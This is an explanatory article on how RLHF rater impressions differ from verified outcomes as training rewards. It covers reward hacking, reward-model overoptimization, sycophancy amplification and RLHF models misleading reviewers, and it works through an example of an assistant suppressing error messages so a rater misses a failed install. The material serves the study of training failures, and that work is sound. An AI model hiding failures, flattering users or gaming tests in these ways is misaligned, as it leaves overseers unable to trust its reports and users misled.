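# Training on Rater Impressions versus Training on Verified Outcomes

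## What a training signal can measure

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. They then train it on feedback. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A program may compare the last line of a maths solution with an answer key, which measures whether the solution reached the right number. A paid annotator may read two chatbot replies and pick the one that seems better. That choice measures how a reply looks to a reader, so a model trained on it may learn to please readers without learning to do better work.

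### How a score changes a model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes one version of the training loop as sampling several answers to each question, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions.

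A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), shows the arithmetic. As Kim and Yun (2026) set it out in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

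Suppose the policy writes four programs, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rewarded program and lowers it for the tokens in the other three. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

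This calculation uses only the number. The same formula makes working programs more likely if the program got its 1 because it worked, and reassuring comments more likely if it got its 1 because of its comments. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) therefore describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as one procedure. RLHF usually learns from people's comparisons between outputs, while RLVR uses a program to check the result. The two differ in what they reward and by how much.

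### A program, its reviewer and its tests

One of Lambert's examples is a prompt for a function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. Suppose the policy writes a tidy version with clear variable names, correct handling of the two starting values, and a loop that stops one iteration too early. A reviewer with a few minutes to read it recognises the usual pattern and approves. When hidden tests run the function, fib(0) and fib(1) return the correct values, but fib(10) returns 34 instead of 55.

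The reviewer's approval is *impression-based feedback*, a score that depends on how an output appears to a judge. A *judge* scores an output by reading it, and can be a paid annotator, a user or another model. The failed test is a *verified outcome*, a result that doesn't depend on how persuasive the output is, and the procedure that establishes it is a *check*. Checks include answer keys, hidden tests, proof checkers and waiting to see what happens. In RLVR, the reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though Lambert notes that some developers give partial credit. He also recalls that the group that coined the name first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but changed it because a test can accept many different correct programs without anyone having written down a single right answer.

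Checks can be wrong too. A function that only stores the right values for 0, 1 and 10 would pass all three tests without computing anything. So a check, like a judge, has a *false positive rate*, which is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. A careful reviewer can easily have a lower rate than a thin set of tests. Checks and judges differ in which changes to an output can raise its score. A confident comment at the top of the program may raise the score a reader gives, but it doesn't affect the test results because it doesn't change what fib(10) returns.

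An automated score can still be an impression. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict a judge's scores and use it in the judge's place. The reward model still scores by reading rather than by checking. This is true even of what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from solutions that a check has already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it too is a judge, because it estimates from the text alone how likely a solution is to be correct.

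For many tasks, no check exists. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive answer, so a scorer has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness.

### True quality, the human rating and the training reward

To say whether a model has improved or only looks improved, one needs separate names for quality, for the rating and for the number used in training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, supply them:

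- R* is what the developers truly want, such as the correctness of an answer. It usually takes experts without a time limit to establish, which makes it too expensive for training at scale.
- R-human is the rating that developers collect in practice, typically from individuals under time pressure.
- R-train is the reward that the policy actually receives, typically a cheap automatic stand-in for R-human.

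In their programming task, the three quantities can differ for the same program. R* was 1 if a program passed all of a problem's tests, 34 on average. R-human came from programmers who had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Wen and colleagues observed that such reviewers wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set R-train to 1 whenever a program passed the two easiest tests. By that rule, the broken Fibonacci function has R-train = 1, since it returns the correct values for fib(0) and fib(1). It also has R-human = 1, because its hurried reviewer judged it correct, but its R* is 0.

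R-train, which requires passing only two easy tests, is a weak check built to imitate reviewers' impressions. Its correlation with the reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one reviewer and another. R*, which measures correctness, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

R* may also be unreliable. On the same paper's reading-comprehension task, the "correct" answers came from panels of three to five people without time limits, so R* was itself a human judgement, though a better-informed one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes this as a deliberate workaround for tasks without ground truth, in which more knowledgeable people supply the reference verdict and people with less time or expertise do the labelling. The workaround is reasonable, but comparing the experts' verdicts with the labellers' will not reveal a mistake that both groups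 share.

With this notation the central failure gets an operational test. Training has produced *optimization for appearance* if R-human or R-train rises, R* does not rise with it, and judges accept a larger share of wrong outputs than before. Wen and colleagues phrase their version in terms of proportion: approval grows by more than correctness does, while the reviewers' error rate and false positive rate go up. The false positive rate here is the share of outputs with R-human = 1 among those with R* = 0. (The paper's printed formula has R-train in that place, but its text and its human study concern people's ratings.)

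The condition about wrong outputs is needed because approval and correctness rates alone can't show whether reviewers have become worse at rejecting broken programs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a policy's 100 programs work, and that reviewers approve 30 of the working programs and 15 of the 60 broken ones. Approval is 45% and the false positive rate is 25%. After training, 40 programs still work, but approval has risen to 54%. Reviewers might now approve 39 working programs and still 15 broken ones because the code has become easier to follow, which is a real gain even though R* has not changed. Or they might still approve 30 working programs but now approve 24 broken ones, which raises the false positive rate to 40%.

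Wen and colleagues compute the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Reviewers are easier to fool on harder questions, so without this restriction, a shift towards harder questions could be mistaken for a change in how convincing the errors are.

Optimization for appearance is narrower than *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Wen and colleagues list older cases of reward hacking, including a boat in a video game that circled to hit the same target repeatedly for points and a summarizer that scored well on an automatic metric with barely readable text. In both cases, R-train rose without R*, but anyone who looked at the output could see that something was wrong. Optimization for appearance also misleads the person who looks at the output. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF produced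 it in their experiments. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, traces much of that result to faults in the experimental set-up but does not dispute that the incentive exists.

### Why "process versus outcome" is a different question

Much of the literature sorts training methods into process-based and outcome-based ones, but an outcome-based method does not necessarily use verified outcomes. *The spectrum* (2022), an early essay on the distinction from the research organisation Ought, calls a system outcome-based if developers optimize it on how well it does empirically, and process-based if they judge whether each part of the work is the right thing to do. One of its outcome-based examples is a search engine tuned to win high ratings from users. The category therefore includes both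 user ratings, which are impressions, and wins at chess, which are facts.

The contrast between rater impressions and verified outcomes combines at least three separate choices: whether the score attaches to each step or to the finished result (its *grain*), whether it rests on an impression or a check (its *basis*), and whether it comes before or after the consequences of the output are known (its *timing*). *Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) already treats grain (single tokens, steps or whole outputs) and the source of the score (a program or a model) as independent dimensions.

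Some experiments that compare feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps also use a different scorer for each, so a difference in results could come from either change. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Every final answer was a whole number, so a program could compare it with the key. They had no reliable program for checking the steps, so they hired annotators, who saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a later experiment that also used automatic checking for final answers and human checking for steps.

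Uesato and colleagues also point out that when a person scores a step, it can be unclear whether they are judging the step itself or going by how things turned out.

Formal proof allows feedback on process that doesn't depend on a reader's opinion. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical proof is a sequence of commands, called tactics, that reduce a goal to simpler goals until none remain. Lean accepts or rejects the proof as a whole and also records which tactics contain errors. Kim and Yun use both results to score each tactic. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error receive one value, and the faulty tactic and everything after it receive another, because the later tactics depend on an invalid step. This check covers only whether a tactic is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion.

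Raters can also judge a finished result by how it looks. The reviewer who approves the Fibonacci function does this, as does every annotator who prefers one complete chatbot reply to another.

A training signal can be collected before or after an action's consequences. Ought gives the example of an adviser on business decisions, which its developers could train on actions that look good to a supervisor beforehand or on the returns that the decisions later bring. But a signal collected afterwards can still be an impression rather than a verified outcome. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction. Users would rate it after the consequences, but it might raise those ratings by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

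The table classifies the main methods, in their usual form, by these choices. In constitutional methods, a model judges text against written principles. In debate, an opponent argues against an answer before the judge decides.

| Method | Grain | Basis | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Finished answer | Impression: annotators, then a reward model that imitates them | Usually before |
| Constitutional methods | Finished answer | Impression: a model reads the text | Before |
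| Debate | Finished answer, with the arguments about it | Impression, formed after hearing an opponent | Before |
| Human step labels | Each step | Impression, sometimes with a reference solution at hand | Before |
| RLVR | Finished answer or program | Check: answer key or tests | After a test run, before real use |
| Proof checker | Whole proof, each step, or both | Check: formal rules | Makes no difference, since a valid proof stays valid |

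In practice, some of these entries overlap. Human step labels are expensive, so developers usually train a process reward model on them and use it to score the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) stresses that such models are learned and can be biased or open to reward hacking, whereas an outcome reward is hard to hack if the check behind it is trustworthy. Scoring each step gives the policy more information about where it went wrong, but the scores are less reliable than a trustworthy outcome check.

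A rubric can combine verified checks and impressions in a single score. It breaks quality into explicit criteria, such as whether a reply stays under a word limit or whether its tone suits a child, and adds up the scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the approach, describes a method that sends each criterion to either a deterministic program or a model acting as judge, depending on what the criterion requires. When a model does all the grading, the criteria make the reward easier to inspect, but the reward still rests on impressions. *Autorubric* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own scores. It also describes using a second model to regrade the trained policy's answers, to see how far the improvement depended on the original judge. This is a useful precaution, but it compares one impression with another, and two models with similar biases could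 both be wrong about R*.

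## How a judge's errors become the thing that is learned

Training makes every output that a judge or check accepts more common, including the wrong ones, so an error that is rare at the start can come to dominate what the policy produces. If the policy didn't change, accepting wrong outputs would only make the scores a little inaccurate.

### A worked example of selection

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a policy can work in two ways. Honest work is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A persuasive style puts more effort into sounding sure and is right only 50% of the time, but the judge accepts 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The approval rates are:

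$$\text{honest: } 0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.66$$

$$\text{persuasive: } 0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.70 = 0.825$$

Training therefore favours the persuasive style, although it is wrong more often. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each style's share of outputs by $e^{\text{reward}}$, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The odds of persuasive against honest work then grow by a factor of $e^{0.165}$, about 1.18, per round. If the persuasive style starts at 1% of outputs, it reaches half of them after about 28 rounds and 99% after about 56.

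The damage comes from the judge's error rates differing between the two styles, not from the 30% error rate alone. If the judge accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones in both styles, the persuasive style would score only 0.60 and honest work would score higher. In general, if a scorer accepts a share $t$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones in every style, a style whose answers are right a share $a$ of the time scores $f + (t-f)a$, which rises with $a$ whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly concludes that in RLVR with random errors, the errors mostly slow training down if $t - f$ is positive, but training makes the policy worse if it is negative.

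If a check replaces the judge and passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, in either style, honest work scores higher, at 0.62 against 0.525 for the persuasive style. But a trick, such as storing the answers to likely test inputs, might be right only 10% of the time and still get 80% of its wrong answers past the check. It would then score $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$, more than honest work.

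An audit before training would probably miss this. If the policy uses the trick in one answer in 1,000 and does honest work in the rest, the check's measured false positive rate is about 5.2%. In the same model of training, more than half of the outputs still use the trick after about 35 rounds, and making it ten times rarer at the start adds only about a dozen rounds. Once every output uses the trick, the reward has risen from 0.62 to 0.82 while accuracy has fallen from 60% to 10%. The highest false positive rate that the policy can find therefore matters more than the average one. However, the trick has to pass the check often enough to make up for its lost accuracy. Here it would lose to honest work if fewer than about 58% of its wrong answers passed.

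### Which errors training finds

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise correct check for sums of decimal numbers. One version gave full reward to any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write Python-like code and then make up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the policy's final accuracy as 0.6%, against 85.6% with the correct check. Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less harm because the word tended to open ordinary step-by-step solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

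Another of their comparisons separates the pattern of a check's errors from their rate. One check accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced a worse policy, probably because it pushed the policy's answers steadily too high or too low.

They also found that the process has a limit, since phrases that were rare at the start and were associated with worse answers became rarer still and did no harm. The simple model above can't show this, because it assigns a trick its average reward even in rounds when the policy never uses it.

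The model also treats the trick as a single habit that works on many problems. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show how much depends on this. In theory, the best policy under a penalty for moving away from a reference policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference policy's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A right answer and a wrong one that the check accepts both have $r = 1$, so both grow by the same factor. The wrong answer's share of the accepted answers stays where it was. A trick that starts out rare would stay rare.

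Real training differs from this because the same weights produce the answers to all prompts, so an update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a check that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16%, although results varied widely between runs and the median was slightly below the starting point. With a larger learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. The choice of which errors to fix first also matters, because two repairs that removed the same number of errors left the model's accuracy up to 38 points apart.

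Some faulty checks do little damage, perhaps because each gap is specific to one problem and gives the policy no general habit to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study of programming tests with naturally occurring gaps, found that training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed, though close to half of the reward that leaked through those gaps still went to programs with real bugs.

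### Goodhart's law and reward models

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens when a reward model stands in for a human judge.

Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one that the gold model scored higher counted as the preferred answer. They used these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score as they optimized against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that the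 proxy scores highest.

The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured how far the outputs had moved from the original policy's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root as the distance $d$. Setting the original policy's gold score to zero, they found that these curves fitted:

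$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that the policy is worse than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

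Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the loss. A penalty on KL divergence did not improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like early stopping, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score still brings half a point of quality on average. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. They did not expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they caution that the curves may not hold for policies that are.

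*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, and showed that the problem persists without a separate reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if extreme overestimates are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" error), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors.

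Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the gain by only about 40%. Letting the policy move further without more data adds nothing and risks the downturn.

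The same divergence appears when a language model grades against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores from a weak training judge rose sharply while those from a panel of stronger models levelled off. A training judge that agreed with the panel 92% of the time narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the notation of the previous section, Gao and colleagues measured the gap between R-train and R-human, using the gold model as R-human. They did not measure the gap between R-human and R*, which arises when, for example, labellers choose an output that only appears to match what they want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this second gap can arise when the judge sees only part of what the policy did.

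*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while annotators watched flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because both movements looked the same on screen.

In Lang and colleagues' model, a sequence of events $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file. From this the evaluator forms a belief $B$ about which events $s'$ could have produced it, and rates the observation by its expected value:

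$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true value $J$ and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, selects a policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. They define two ways in which this can go wrong, relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the evaluator overestimates the policy's results by more, on average, and its apparent value is higher.
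- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the policy's results by less, on average, but its true value is lower. The policy has paid too much to make its work look good.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. If RLHF would select a policy that is not truly optimal and would not select one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the optimal one.

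Let $E^+$ be the judge's average overestimate of a policy's return and $E^-$ the average underestimate, so that $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$. The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ is larger. It must therefore have a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification, or both.

In their simple example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the CUDA installation with a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures and would subtract a further $r$ points if they knew.

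When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If they put probability $p_H$ on a hidden failure, the log looks worth $1 - p_H(5+r)$. A visible failure is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding failures therefore looks better whenever

$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the incentive to hide a failure disappears only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals one. Suppose the installation works half the time and $p_H$ is 0.5. Installing with visible errors is worth 3.5 points, and the evaluator values it correctly. Hiding the errors is worth 3 points but looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator, so RLHF selects hiding.

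More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and $p_H$ is 0.9. The best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, but the silent log makes that look worth −4.4 to the rater. Attempting the installation with visible errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is an example of overjustification, in which the assistant takes a bad gamble because the result will be visible.

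Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the learning procedure. In three of four simulated cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary RLHF had not. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the procedure could not infer from the ratings how much the evaluator disliked having errors hidden. The approach also requires knowing what the evaluator believes, and real people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work by modelling what evaluators believe about the features of an outcome that matter to them.

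### Is a check only a judge with different blind spots?

The algebra of Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't depend on the evaluator being human. A program that searches the log for error messages would also reward an assistant for suppressing them. This supports a broader objection to the distinction between judges and checks. An answer key checks only the final answer, and a test suite tests a function on only a few inputs. Gupta and Joshi point out that even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem. Training pushes a model towards the wrong outputs that these checks accept, just as it pushes a model towards outputs that fool a human judge.

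The gaps can be large. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a widely used benchmark in which an automated attacker found a wrong software patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Policies learn to exploit such gaps during training.

A check's acceptance does not depend on rhetoric. In the earlier example, switching from the judge to the check removed the persuasive style's whole advantage, and only a different kind of trick could bring the error back. Real scorers show a similar pattern. On one set of competition maths problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a rule-based answer check accepted no wrong answers, though it rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that model judges sometimes approve "master key" responses that contain no solution, such as a single colon, which an answer key would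 reject.

Training will exploit a check's errors too, but the resulting wrong answers may be easier to spot than those that fool a judge. A program that passes by storing the expected answers hasn't been trained to look convincing, so someone who reads it may well notice. A persuasive wrong answer has already been selected for getting past readers, so another reader is a poor safeguard. Adding the missing test can also often close a gap in a check for good. Gupta and Joshi describe one automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. Judges can improve as well. Retraining one on the phrases that had fooled it cut its average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that got between 9% and 31% of wrong answers past the retrained judges.

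## RLHF: learning from annotators' comparisons

RLHF suits questions whose answers can't be verified. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the example of which of two poems is better. Developers also use RLHF on questions that have right answers, and for these, an annotator may prefer a wrong answer.

### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a policy that developers have already trained to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators then see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they think is better. In the basic version, the data include only the choice, not the reason for it.

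Developers next train a reward model to predict these choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that annotators prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

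Equal rewards predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If an answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose it and 1.31 when they chose the other, so choices that the reward model failed to predict change it the most. Over many comparisons of the same two answers, the loss is lowest when the gap in reward equals the log-odds of the annotators' choices. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, that gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

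Finally, developers train the policy to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

This is the KL penalty from the previous section, with strength $\beta$. It penalizes a shift towards accuracy as much as an equally large shift towards flattery. A common algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO).

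A slight preference among annotators can therefore become a strong habit in the policy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and annotators prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 60% of the time (the numbers here are invented). The best policy under the penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. If the starting model agreed 10% of the time, the trained policy agrees 14% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 86% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. The reward model represents the annotators' preference correctly in both cases, so the increase comes from the optimization.

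*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user's false or unsound belief. Shapira and colleagues proved that RLHF increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, there is little sycophancy to amplify. Sycophancy may not increase even when annotators favour agreement in most comparisons, because a few lopsided losses for agreeing answers can outweigh many narrow wins.

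They then tested public reward models on factual questions with a user's mistaken guess added, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. Optimizing against the reward models by keeping the highest-scoring of several samples made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

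### What annotators over-reward

Much of the early evidence on annotators' biases came from two 2023 papers. Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, for the finding that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that annotators also tend to favour longer answers and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards length in the comparisons.

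These patterns don't show how much of the bias comes from annotators and how much the reward model adds. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured both for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, when only one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

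Answers with lists might also have been better in other ways, so Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote it again to produce a matching plain version. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a strong reward model's (+0.36). The reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of all cases, and in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness.

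A reward model can therefore have a bias that its annotators barely share. The policy then learns to exploit a gap between R-train and R-human, and people may not like the result. However, the reward models favoured agreement about as often as people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding comparisons in which the exaggerated answer loses. This cut the rate of conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. But correcting one feature at a time has risks. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that pressure removed from length is most likely to move to agreement and expressed confidence. It also cites two methods for removing length bias that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had good reason to want a longer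 answer.

Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, so a study that counts every agreeing answer as flattery will overstate the bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which used crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which gathered judgements from annotators in five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

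The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on the annotators and the instructions they receive. In personal advice, the bias also takes milder forms than endorsing a falsehood. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

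Sycophancy also has other sources, and preference training may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Their three benchmarks measured whether a model abandons correct answers when the user pushes back, sides with the user's stated opinions, and protects the user's self-image. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

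These models learned from preferences without a separate reward model, so the result may not carry over fully to the pipeline described above. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point. In Yang and colleagues' scores, one model, OLMo 3, sided with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage of RLVR, which trains on verified outcomes. The scores alone don't show what in that stage caused the rise.

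### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

A model's tendency to agree or to write at length is fairly easy to measure. Testing whether RLHF makes its mistakes more convincing is harder, because people must judge answers whose correctness the researchers know independently. Wen and colleagues ran such a study on two tasks, with about 150 hours of human evaluation.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. The second used APPS, a set of programming problems, and the policy wrote Python programs to solve them. The starting models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, after supervised fine-tuning on each task.

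Wen and colleagues then trained these models with PPO in three set-ups:

- **QuALITY with a task-specific reward model.** It learned to imitate people's ratings of individual answers and their supporting arguments.
- **QuALITY with a general reward model.** It learned from 38,716 comparisons in Chatbot Arena.
- **APPS with two easy tests.** The reward was the weak check described in the first section.

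Only the general reward model learned from pairwise comparisons, so only its set-up followed the full pipeline described above. The programming set-up used neither human ratings nor a reward model during training.

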